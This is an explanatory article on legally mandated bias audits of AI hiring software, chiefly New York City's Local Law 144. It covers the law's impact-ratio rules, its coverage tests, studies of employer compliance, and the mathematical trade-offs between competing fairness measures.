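# Legally required audits of AI model properties that have no agreed definition

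## What a legally required audit consists of

A legally required audit of an AI system is one in which a law obliges a company to have someone outside it compare the system with stated criteria and report a conclusion. The practice comes from finance, where outside accountants check a company's books each year. Lawmakers have begun to apply it to software that helps decide who gets a job, and more recently to the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

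Financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules, but an auditor of an AI system may have little more than a word such as "bias" or "safety", which experts define in several ways and measure in even more. A law can name such a property without defining it, which leaves someone else to define it later. The fullest evidence of how this works in practice comes from New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which requires yearly bias audits of certain hiring and promotion software. Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 16 experts and practitioners working under the law for *Auditing Work* (2024), note that it was the first to create a system of third-party audits for AI.

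### The parts of an audit requirement

A complete audit requirement has seven parts. The first is a coverage rule, which determines whose systems must be audited. The second is the property the law requires auditors to examine, such as bias, safety or political neutrality. A measure turns the property into a number or a finding. For bias in hiring, this might be the share of women who pass a screening compared with the share of men. A threshold is the value at which the result counts as a failure or triggers some duty. The measure and the rule for judging its result together make up the criteria, which an auditor needs in order to pass or fail a system rather than only describe it.

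The remaining parts are an auditor, a report, and a consequence. The auditor needs to be independent of the company but also needs access to data that the company or its software supplier holds. Someone has to decide who gets to read the report. The consequence could be a fine, an order to stop using the system, a lawsuit that relies on the findings, or only bad publicity.

A legislature can write some of these parts itself and leave the rest to an agency, the auditor or the audited company. New York wrote a good deal itself and also left a good deal to others.

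### Local Law 144

The law grew out of an older campaign, supported by civil rights advocates, to regulate the algorithms that the city government used. Attention later moved to commercial hiring software. The City Council passed the bill on 10 November 2021, and it became law that December without the mayor's signature. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2023, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which had to write the detailed rules, went through two drafts and two rounds of public comment before adopting the final version in April 2023. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

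The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool" (AEDT), roughly software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The audit must compare outcomes by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined, so that Black women, for example, appear as a separate group. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants and employees who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but under the department's rules the employer does not have to offer one.

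The law penalizes a missing audit or a missing notice, but not a bad result. It sets no maximum disparity, and *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law does not require an employer to act on an audit that seems to show discrimination. Other federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply. Groves and colleagues trace the design to a belief in transparency, namely that employers and software vendors will want better audit results if job-seekers can see them.

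### Rates, ratios and the four-fifths rule

The Council required a bias audit to assess a tool's "disparate impact", a term from US discrimination law for a practice that harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The Council also named the groups, but it gave no formula for disparate impact, so the department had to supply one.

For tools that pick people, the department's formula uses each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, so the men's impact ratio is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 and the women's is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

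Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer, so there is no selection to count. For these tools, the department's draft rule of September 2022 calculated the impact ratio by dividing a group's average score by the average of the highest-scoring group. The final rule instead compares groups by scoring rate, which is the share of a group's applicants who score above the median of the whole sample.

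The change of formula can greatly alter the result. If four men score 60, 60, 60 and 20, and four women score 55, 55, 55 and 35, both groups average 50, so the women's impact ratio under the draft formula is a perfect 1. The median of all eight scores is 55. Three of the four men score above it and none of the women do, so the women's ratio under the final formula is 0. Either calculation fits the Council's term, "disparate impact". Because the law named the property but didn't specify how to measure it, an agency's choice between two reasonable formulas decided what employers would have to publish.

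Neither version included a threshold, though US employment law has a well-known candidate, the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (also called disparate impact). In the first example, the women's ratio is exactly 0.80. If one fewer woman had advanced, it would have been 0.78, below the threshold.

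The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace discrimination laws, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio under 0.8 can lead to scrutiny, and the employer then has to justify its procedure. A ratio above 0.8 creates a presumption in the employer's favour but does not rule out a claim. Groves and colleagues also report that critics consider the figure an arbitrary bureaucratic compromise with no empirical basis.

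Local Law 144 does not adopt even this rule of thumb. The final rule includes a sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.33. Under Local Law 144 alone, an employer with that result can post it and keep using the tool.

New York took many of these requirements from federal texts, some of which the federal government is now moving to withdraw. The law takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form on which larger employers report the make-up of their workforce. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the form, after a 2–1 vote that Greene (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. According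 to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 found the guidelines' approach to disparate impact inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal statute against job discrimination. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines.

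The city's formula would still apply after all this, because the department wrote it out in full. The categories are less secure, because the law defines them as those that employers must report on the federal form. If that duty disappears, the definition will refer to an obligation that nobody has. A court might well interpret it to mean the categories required in 2021, but the text is unclear on this.

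### What an auditor needs before saying yes

Accountants have long had to decide when something is definite enough to audit. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the international standard for work other than checking historical financial statements, such as examining a company's claims about sustainability. It sets conditions that must hold before the work starts, which makes it a useful comparison for bias audits in New York. It does not bind the auditors there, who need neither an accounting qualification nor the city's approval.

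The auditor must first be independent and competent. The subject must be something that people can measure consistently, the auditor must expect to get enough evidence, and the engagement must have a rational purpose and end in a written conclusion. The criteria must be available to the people who will rely on the report, and they must be "suitable", which the standard breaks down into five characteristics. The right-hand column applies each characteristic to hiring software.

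| Characteristic | Meaning in the standard | What it raises for a bias audit |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The results help the intended users make decisions | Would an applicant or a regulator act differently after seeing the number? |
| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions | Is it enough to cover sex and race, and leave out age and disability? |
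| Reliability | Different practitioners get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | Would two auditors with the same data report the same ratio? |
| Neutrality | The results are free from bias | Could the company choose whichever measure flatters its tool? |
| Understandability | The intended users can understand the results | Does a job-seeker know what 0.8 means? |

A bare instruction to audit a tool "for bias" fails this test, most clearly on reliability. One auditor could compare average scores and another the shares above the median, and the example of eight imaginary applicants above shows how much their results could differ. The standard also states that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria.

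When a law names a property without defining it, an auditor following the standard should first raise the problem with the client and, if nobody can fix it, decline the work. If the law compels the auditor to accept, the auditor may not claim in the report to have followed the standard. An auditor who discovers the problem partway through the audit must consider withdrawing. One who stays on must qualify the conclusion, give an adverse one, or decline to give any.

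In practice, the easier option for an auditor with a client and a deadline is to write the missing criteria. The standard permits criteria made for a single engagement, so long as the result does not mislead the intended users, and it regards the engagement as more likely to have a rational purpose if those users helped choose them. This is a problem for mandated audits. A hiring audit is meant to protect job applicants, but they take no part in choosing the criteria, while the company that needs the report does and is usually paying for it. A gap in the law therefore tends to leave the choice of measure to the auditor and the company, which have the most interest in a favorable result.

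When a law prescribes criteria, the auditor largely avoids this difficulty. Under the standard, the auditor presumes such criteria are suitable unless something indicates otherwise, and this presumably applies to New York's impact ratio. But the presumption rests on the authority of whoever issued the criteria, so it is not evidence that the ratio measures what people mean by bias. The standard also includes a warning that criteria designed for reporting to a regulator may not suit a broader group of readers.

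New York's law sets no threshold, so the auditor has nothing to reach a verdict on, and the legal minimum is a set of calculations. An accountant might not call that assurance. It looks closer to an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the practitioner carries out specified steps and reports the results. ISAE 3000 expressly excludes such engagements from its scope.

### Hollow audits and unenforceable requirements

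An audit requirement can fail in two ways. It can produce hollow audits, which meet the letter of the law but leave the reader knowing little about the property the law names. It can also be unenforceable, because a regulator cannot detect or prove a breach or because a court will not uphold the requirement.

The "bias audit" required by New York's Local Law 144 covers less than its name suggests. It compares rates across sex and race but leaves out disability, age and religion, although employment law protects people on those grounds too. For this reason, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "disparate impact audit" instead. Gerchick and colleagues recall that when the law took effect, news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law does not require.

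A broad requirement can fail in the opposite way. Suppose a city requires hiring tools to be "free of unfair bias" and requires an independent auditor to confirm it. This covers everything the narrow formula misses, but an employer can hire an auditor who prefers a measure on which the tool does well. A regulator who disagrees has to show that a different measure was the right one, and the law provides no standard for deciding that.

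Fixing one of these faults can make the other worse. With a fixed formula, anyone who has the data can recompute the result, so a false report is comparatively easy to expose. But a formula also gives companies a number to aim at. Wright and colleagues observe that employers and developers already have strong incentives to target 0.8, even though the four-fifths rule is only a convention. A tool tuned to reach 0.8 may be no fairer in ways the ratio doesn't measure. Broader wording covers those aspects of fairness but leaves more room for argument.

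Adding a consequence for a low ratio would create a similar problem. If New York banned every tool with a ratio below 0.8, the audits would matter far more, but employers would also have a much stronger incentive to argue that their software falls outside the law.

The conflict is only partial. Gerchick and colleagues recommend central repositories for audit reports, which would make missing or altered reports easier to spot without narrowing what auditors look at. A law can also have both failures. Local Law 144 has a narrow measure, and it lets employers judge for themselves whether their software counts as an AEDT, so an outsider who finds no audit report on a company's website cannot tell whether the company has broken the law.

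## Who is covered, and why a missing audit report proves little

Local Law 144 covers a hiring tool only if both the software and the employer's use of it meet certain conditions. The law's text, published by the City of New York, defines the software broadly, as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. It excludes ordinary office tools such as spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets. The condition about use is harder to apply, because the output must "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" and the Council did not explain how much help counts as substantial.

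### The three tests

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had to supply the explanation. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer meets the condition if it does any one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone;
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

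A tool can require an audit even if it does not make the final hiring decision. In one of the rule's examples, an employer that uses software only to screen résumés and schedule interviews still needs an audit.

Under the weighting test, two employers can use the same software and have different legal duties. Suppose both license a program that scores recorded video interviews. One employer bases 40% of its decision on the score and 30% each on the résumé and a manager's interview, so the law applies. The other gives all three equal weight, so the law does not apply unless the employer lets the score overrule the other two. If the law does not apply, the employer does not have to have the program audited or notify applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an article about a study the organization helped run, gives a similar example involving software that analyzes a candidate's voice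 and body language.

The test compares the tool's weight only with the weights of the other criteria, which can produce odd results. The law does not cover a score that makes up half of a decision if an interview makes up the other half, but it does cover a score that makes up only a fifth if eight other criteria count for a tenth each.

Many recruiters probably don't use percentages. Someone who reads a résumé with a score beside it may not know which mattered more, and an outsider is even less likely to find out. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls coverage a "highly fact-specific" question and advises employers to examine how they weigh each tool's output in practice.

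The law on AI hiring tools covers a tool if an employer relies solely on it, gives it the most weight, or uses it to overrule a person. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* leaves out the last two tests, describing the law as applying to employers that depend solely on AI to screen applicants. Some employers have posted statements that they do not rely solely on such tools, but that alone does not exempt them.

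### How the definition narrowed

S.T.O.P., a New York group that campaigns against surveillance, had wanted a much wider definition. In November 2020, while the bill was before the Council, the group called the bill's definition "underinclusive" in a letter, *Re Int 1894-2020 Sale of Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2020). It suggested covering any software, system or process that aims to "automate, aid, or replace" human decisions relevant to employment. Under that wording, the weight an employer gave to a score would not have mattered.

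The reach of the law that the Council passed a year later depended on whether a tool "substantially" assists a decision, and the department then defined that word narrowly. A score that counts for a third of a decision arguably assists it substantially in the ordinary sense. But the first draft rule, published in September 2022 in DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), required the output to be the only factor, the heaviest factor, or one that served to "overrule or modify" a conclusion drawn from other factors. Lawyers for employers immediately noticed that this narrowed the law. Littler's *New York City Proposes Regulations* (2022) reported that the draft would "define and limit" the law's scope. *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law to Regulate Use*, on the legal news site Mondaq, concluded that the law probably did not cover a tool whose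 output was neither the only factor nor the most significant one.

The words "or modify" could still cover software that changes a recruiter's judgment without overruling it, as when a recruiter ranks an applicant fifth and moves her up to third after seeing her score. A lot of advisory software works this way. In December 2022 the department issued a second draft, also titled *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), which dropped "or modify". The department said it wanted to make sure the definition was "focused". The final rule kept the shorter wording.

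The department widened a different part of the definition in the final rule. Both drafts had limited the law to software whose makers refined it through cross-validation or with training and testing data, which are standard ways of building a model and checking it on new cases. The final rule removed that condition, so simpler statistical formulas can also count if they meet one of the three tests of use.

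The department attributed its changes to issues raised in public comments. The docket for the second draft, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, lists 19 comments, from software vendors, auditors, employers, law firms, academics and the New York Civil Liberties Union among others. In one, the hospital system NYU Langone Health told the department that it needed data analytics to process its job applications. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, or about 29 for each. For an employer of that size, the definition determines whether a routine part of hiring needs a yearly audit.

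### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance* is the most detailed study of how employers responded. The researchers recruited 155 students at Cornell University and trained them for an hour to look for audit reports and notices as a job-seeker would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, the students searched the websites of 391 employers and their profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and recorded anything that looked relevant. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

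| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Students who found nothing had clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 for an audit report. Some employers put the documents in a website footer, others in an FAQ or a downloadable file.

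Consumer Reports also emailed employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. Twenty-six replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Of the other three, two supplied audit reports. The third used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

The researchers drew their sample mainly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates and from the country's top 100 internship providers, so it leans toward professional jobs and does not represent New York employers in general. They also included employers identified in a pilot search for posted audits, so the 5% (18 out of 391) that had posted one is probably higher than the share among similar employers.

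Other limits have the opposite effect. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants, and they may have missed reports posted in obscure places. They also searched in the law's first months, when few firms had experience auditing hiring software.

### Null compliance and the missing denominator

An employer with no audit report has broken the law only if the law covers it, and only the employer knows the facts that decide this. The 5% figure therefore can't be treated as the share of employers that obeyed the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance. The term refers to the public's uncertainty, since each employer in fact either complies, breaks the law or has no duty under it.

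The paper lists seven possible explanations for a missing report or notice. In two of them, the employer may have no duty. It might not use an AEDT, or it might use hiring software that it has judged the law does not cover. That judgment could be wrong, but the law provides no formal way to challenge it.

In two more cases, the employer has done at least some of what the law requires, but the search missed it. The employer might have sent its notices by email or post, or put its documents somewhere hard to find. But the rule requires employers to post audit results in a "clear and conspicuous manner", so posting a report where it is too hard to find could itself be a breach.

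In the other three cases, the employer is breaking the law if the law covers its tool. The employer might not know about the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have completed an audit and decided not to post it. Still looking for an auditor doesn't excuse the employer, because an employer may not use a covered tool until it has an audit and has posted the results.

The compliance rate is the number of reports divided by the number of employers that had to post one. The students found 18 reports, but nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered. If it covered 5% of them, 18 reports would mean that nearly all the covered employers complied, but if it covered 60%, hardly any did.

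| Share of the 391 using covered tools | Employers that had to post | Compliance rate implied by 18 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.6 | 92% |
| 10% | 39.1 | 46% |
| 20% | 78.2 | 23% |
| 40% | 156.4 | 12% |
| 60% | 234.6 | 8% |

According to *Null Compliance*, no reliable source gives the share of employers that use AEDTs. Surveys suggest that AI is common in recruitment, but many of the tools used may not meet the three tests. The table also assumes that the law covered all 18 employers that posted a report, though some may have posted out of caution. One employer introduced its audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not an AEDT.

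The city has had the same difficulty. In December 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the department's enforcement. According to a newsletter item reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the audit found that the department struggled to identify breaches, particularly when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. The department lets people report an employer that used an AEDT without the required audit on its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, but complaints are of limited help because an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know that the employer used one.

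Other searches have produced different counts, partly because the law created no central register. The pilot search for *Null Compliance* found reports from 14 employers within a month of the law taking effect. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported finding only five companies' results, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. A year later, Columbia News Service cited a crowd-sourced tracker that listed 25 companies, two of which had since removed their reports. Gerchick and colleagues later assembled 116 audits, though the number of employers may differ. None of these searches could establish how many employers should have posted a report.

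### Whether employers post only the good results

The reports that employers do post may not be typical. *Null Compliance* found 13 distinct reports among the 18, containing 386 impact ratios, and only nine of those ratios were below the four-fifths mark of 0.8. The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, but that figure is less reliable than the count of nine because it matches neither the ratios (377 of 386 is almost 98%) nor the distinct reports (12 of 13 is 92%).

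That number is surprisingly low if the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed are right. They said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit.

The researchers also found that one employer had taken its report down before the student search began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. The employer did not answer when the researchers asked about the removal, and they note that it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Even then, it would normally have had to leave the report up, because the rule requires employers to keep results online for at least six months after they last use the tool, and the law had been in force for less than four months when the search began. The removal would have been lawful if the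 employer had not used the tool since the spring, or if the law had never covered it.

Employers have a legal reason to keep a bad result private, because someone suing them for discrimination could use it as evidence. Even a report with every ratio above 0.8 carries some risk. An employer that posts nothing risks a city fine of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case could cost much more than the fine. The settlement they cite, $365,000 paid by a tutoring company over age discrimination, is smaller than the maximum fine for a year. But an employer also has to consider how likely each penalty is, and Columbia News Service found in September 2024 that the city had brought no enforcement actions. The federal government's more recent retreat from disparate impact may have made posting an audit report less risky, although private plaintiffs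 can still sue.

### Innocent explanations

The shortage of low ratios has some innocent explanations. Developers may have tuned their tools to reach 0.8. Auditors are also allowed to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and they omitted a fifth of the impact ratios for this reason. Small groups are the most likely to show extreme ratios by chance, so leaving them out would remove some low ratios even if nobody meant to hide them. Because the 386 ratios come from only 13 reports, a few tools that perform well could account for a large share of them.

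The auditors' accounts are still good evidence that some employers withhold audit reports, because they describe clients doing so and not just a suspicious pattern in the numbers. They cannot show how many employers do this, and an auditor's impression of the market depends on which companies hire that auditor.

Many missing reports may also have innocent explanations. Some employers have stopped using the software. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told Columbia News Service that people had described giving up AI tools because of the law. Some of his clients worried that this would make their applicant pools less diverse, since they had hoped the software would find people they might otherwise have overlooked.

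Other employers may believe that the law does not cover them, and under such a narrow definition many could be right. The 23 firms that told Consumer Reports they were not covered may be among them, but their answers are weak evidence. Nobody could check those answers, and a firm that knew it was breaking the law had little reason to reply.

### Proposals to close the gap

*Null Compliance* proposes defining coverage by what a tool does. The law would apply to any system that turns job-seekers' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how it is used or built. The two employers with the same video-interview software would then have the same duties. The drawback is that even an employer that barely looks at the score would need an audit, so employers would lose the current incentive to escape the law by relying less on the software. A legislature could also tie coverage to a quantity, as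 some rules for frontier AI developers do with the computing power used in training.

The paper, Consumer Reports, and Gerchick and colleagues all recommend a central database where employers would submit audits in a standard format. Applicants would not have to search website footers, and they could compare tools more easily. The database alone would not explain a missing entry, because outsiders would still need to know which employers use a tool that the law covers.

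State legislators have also tried to widen coverage. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes in NYC's AI Bias Audit* (2024) describes two bills, S7623 and A9315, that would apply whenever AI helps people make employment decisions, even if it is not the main factor. They would also let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors. LegiScan's *NY A09315* (2024) shows that the Assembly bill was still at the introduction stage in May 2024. By then, its official title referred to an "impact assessment" instead of a bias audit.

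A more recent bill could help with the missing denominator. In June 2026 both houses of the state legislature passed a bill that could require businesses with more than 50 employees to file annual reports on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). The reports would help only if employers had to state whether they use software to screen applicants and how much weight they give the results. Reporting whether AI has changed the number of people a company hires would not show whether the company needs an audit.

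## Why different measures of fairness cannot all be met at once

An employer that accepts that Local Law 144 covers its hiring tool has to publish impact ratios, which ignore whether the people the tool selects can do the job. Other common measures of fairness take this into account, and they can lead to the opposite conclusion about the same tool. A better tool can narrow the disagreement but rarely removes it, because the disagreement follows from the arithmetic of the measures.

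### One tool, five measures

Suppose a tool screens 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and the employer later learns which of them were qualified. In group A 50 were qualified and in group B 20 were, so the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. The tool selects 50 people from group A, 40 of them qualified, and 20 from group B, 16 of them qualified.

| Measure | What it compares | Group A | Group B |
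|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants whom the tool selects | 50/100 = 0.50 | 20/100 = 0.20 |
| Precision | Share of those selected who are qualified | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | Share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects | 10/50 = 0.20 | 4/80 = 0.05 |
| False negative rate | Share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects | 10/50 = 0.20 | 4/20 = 0.20 |

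The tool treats the groups equally on precision and false negatives, but not on false positives. Its impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4, half the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

The fifth measure, calibration, applies to tools that give scores. If a calibrated tool gives 100 people in one group a score of 0.7, about 70 of them should be qualified, and the same should hold for every other score and group. A looser version requires only that people with the same score be equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they are in. A yes/no tool has two scores, "yes" and "no". In the example, a "yes" means an 80% chance of being qualified in either group. A "no" means a 20% chance in group A (10 of the 50 people rejected) but a 5% chance in group B (4 of 80), so the tool fails even the looser version.

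Which measure matters most depends on a person's interests. An employer paying for interviews has reason to care about precision, while a qualified applicant cares about the chance of being wrongly rejected. A civil rights group may care most that so few people from group B get interviews. False positives are harder to interpret in hiring, where they benefit the applicant, than in a criminal court, where they can mean a harsher penalty for someone who would not have reoffended.

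### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these measures concerned COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk.

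Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, rejected the charge of bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* objects that these statistics ignored the groups' different base rates of reoffending. The company pointed instead to precision, which was similar across groups because about the same share of defendants rated high risk in each group went on to reoffend. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp tested for calibration, which COMPAS satisfied, and also concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

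Both sides' figures were broadly correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalyzed ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and at any high-risk cut-off of 4 or above, the share of people rated high-risk who reoffended was equal for the two groups. But its error rates differed between the groups across the range of cut-offs, and differences in criminal history explained only part of this gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

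### Why the error rates had to differ

In Chouldechova's data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. She showed that with base rates this far apart, if precision is equal, at least one error rate must differ between the groups. The proof is an identity that links four quantities within any one group: the base rate (p), precision (also called positive predictive value, or PPV), the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR). For a group of N job applicants, the derivation takes three steps.

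1. The group has pN qualified people. The tool rejects a share FNR of them, so it selects pN × (1 − FNR).
2. Of the people the tool selects, a share PPV are qualified and a share 1 − PPV are not. The number of unqualified people it selects is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The group has (1 − p)N unqualified people. Dividing the result of step 2 by this number gives the false positive rate.

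N cancels out, which leaves:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For group A in the hiring example this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Only the base-rate term differs. Two groups with different base rates but the same precision and false negative rate must therefore have different false positive rates, unless the tool makes no false positives or never selects a qualified person.

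A designer can equalize any two of the three measures by giving up the third, but doing so can add many errors. To equalize both error rates in the example, the tool could select 16 unqualified people from group B instead of 4. Its precision in group B would fall to 0.5, and its impact ratio, now 0.64, would still fail the four-fifths rule. To equalize precision and false positives, the tool would have to select only 10 of the 50 qualified people in group A. In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova found that this second approach would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 0.7.

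She suggests that letting precision differ between groups may sometimes be the best option. One way to do that is to use a different cut-off for each group, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars US employers from doing this by race or sex on employment tests.

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that estimate probabilities. They considered three conditions, stated here for hiring:

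- the scores are calibrated within each group;
- qualified people have the same average score in both groups;
- unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

Suppose 50% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified. In a calibrated tool, each group's average score equals its base rate, the share of its members who are qualified. Suppose also that qualified people have the same average score, y, in both groups, and unqualified people have the same average score, x. Group A then requires 0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5, so x = 1 − y. Group B requires 0.2y + 0.8x = 0.2, so x = (1 − y)/4. Both can be true only if y = 1 and x = 0, so every qualified person must score 1 and everyone else 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and other solutions would exist.

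Neither exception is likely to apply to a hiring tool, because nobody can predict job performance perfectly and groups of applicants will rarely have exactly the same base rate. The theorem would still apply if people replaced the software, since it covers any way of assigning scores.

Selection rates, which New York uses, also conflict with the other measures. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that a tool can have equal selection rates and equal error rates only if base rates are equal or its choices are random. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) sort the traditional measures into three families: those that compare scores overall, those that compare errors, and those that compare what a score means. When base rates differ, a score can satisfy measures from two families at once only if it is perfect or useless. They also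 point out that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s, long before COMPAS, found that several proposed definitions of a fair educational or employment test could not all hold together.

A group's selection rate equals p × (1 − FNR)/PPV, where p is the group's base rate, FNR is the false negative rate and PPV is the precision. If FNR and PPV are the same in both groups, they cancel, and the impact ratio is the ratio of the base rates, here 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. A tool that finds qualified people equally well in both groups, and whose selections are equally often correct, will therefore fail the four-fifths rule whenever one group's base rate is less than 80% of the other's.

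### What an auditor can do with this

If a law requires an audit for "bias" without defining it, whoever chooses the measure can often determine the result. From the same data, an auditor working for the vendor of the example tool could accurately report equal precision and equal false negative rates, while one working for rejected applicants could accurately report an impact ratio of 0.4.

Choosing a different measure can't make every tool look good, because the theorems limit how many measures a tool can pass but don't guarantee that it passes any. Suppose the tool selected only 10 people from group B, 4 of them qualified. It would then look bad on all of these measures. Its precision for group B would be 0.4, its false negative rate 0.8 and its false positive rate 0.075, all different from group A's, and the impact ratio would be 0.2.

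The theorems also do not stop a legislature from choosing a measure. A law can consistently require equal false negative rates, or require employers to publish impact ratios, as New York does. But hardly any useful tool could comply with a law that demanded equality on every common measure. A legislature could instead require companies to publish several measures side by side. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) supports reporting several measures in research, because a single measure can hide the trade-off that practitioners most need to see.

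A job-seeker cannot tell from the impact ratio published under New York's rule how a tool treats qualified applicants. Suppose two other groups each have 100 applicants, half of them qualified, and a tool selects 50 people from the first group and 20 from the second. It must reject at least 30 of the 50 qualified people in the second group. The impact ratio is again 0.4, although this tool treats qualified people in the second group far worse than the original tool treated those in group B. The advantage of the ratio is that it is simple to calculate, because an auditor only needs to count who applied and who advanced, and nobody has to decide who was really qualified.

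Adding more measures to an audit would not prove that a tool is fair either. Smola and Smola prove that whenever two groups' data differ, a tool can pass any finite list of measures of the kind they study and still fail another. But they count any statistical difference between the groups as possible unfairness, so the failed measure might be one that no applicant or regulator would care about. Their result is a good reason to distrust a label of "fair", but a weaker objection to a law that names the particular inequality it is meant to prevent.

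### Coming close on several measures

Real audits rarely need exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) examined the conflict when precision and the two error rates may each differ by up to five percentage points between groups. It found that many combinations of these measures become possible when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and in some cases up to 20.

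An exact formula exists for a related set of measures that uses overall accuracy instead of precision. If the allowed margin is γ and the groups' base rates differ by ε, the share of error-rate combinations that can meet all the measures within that margin is 4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε². With a margin of 0.05 and a base-rate gap of 0.1, the share is 1, so any combination can meet them. With the same margin and the example's gap of 0.3, the share falls to 0.56.

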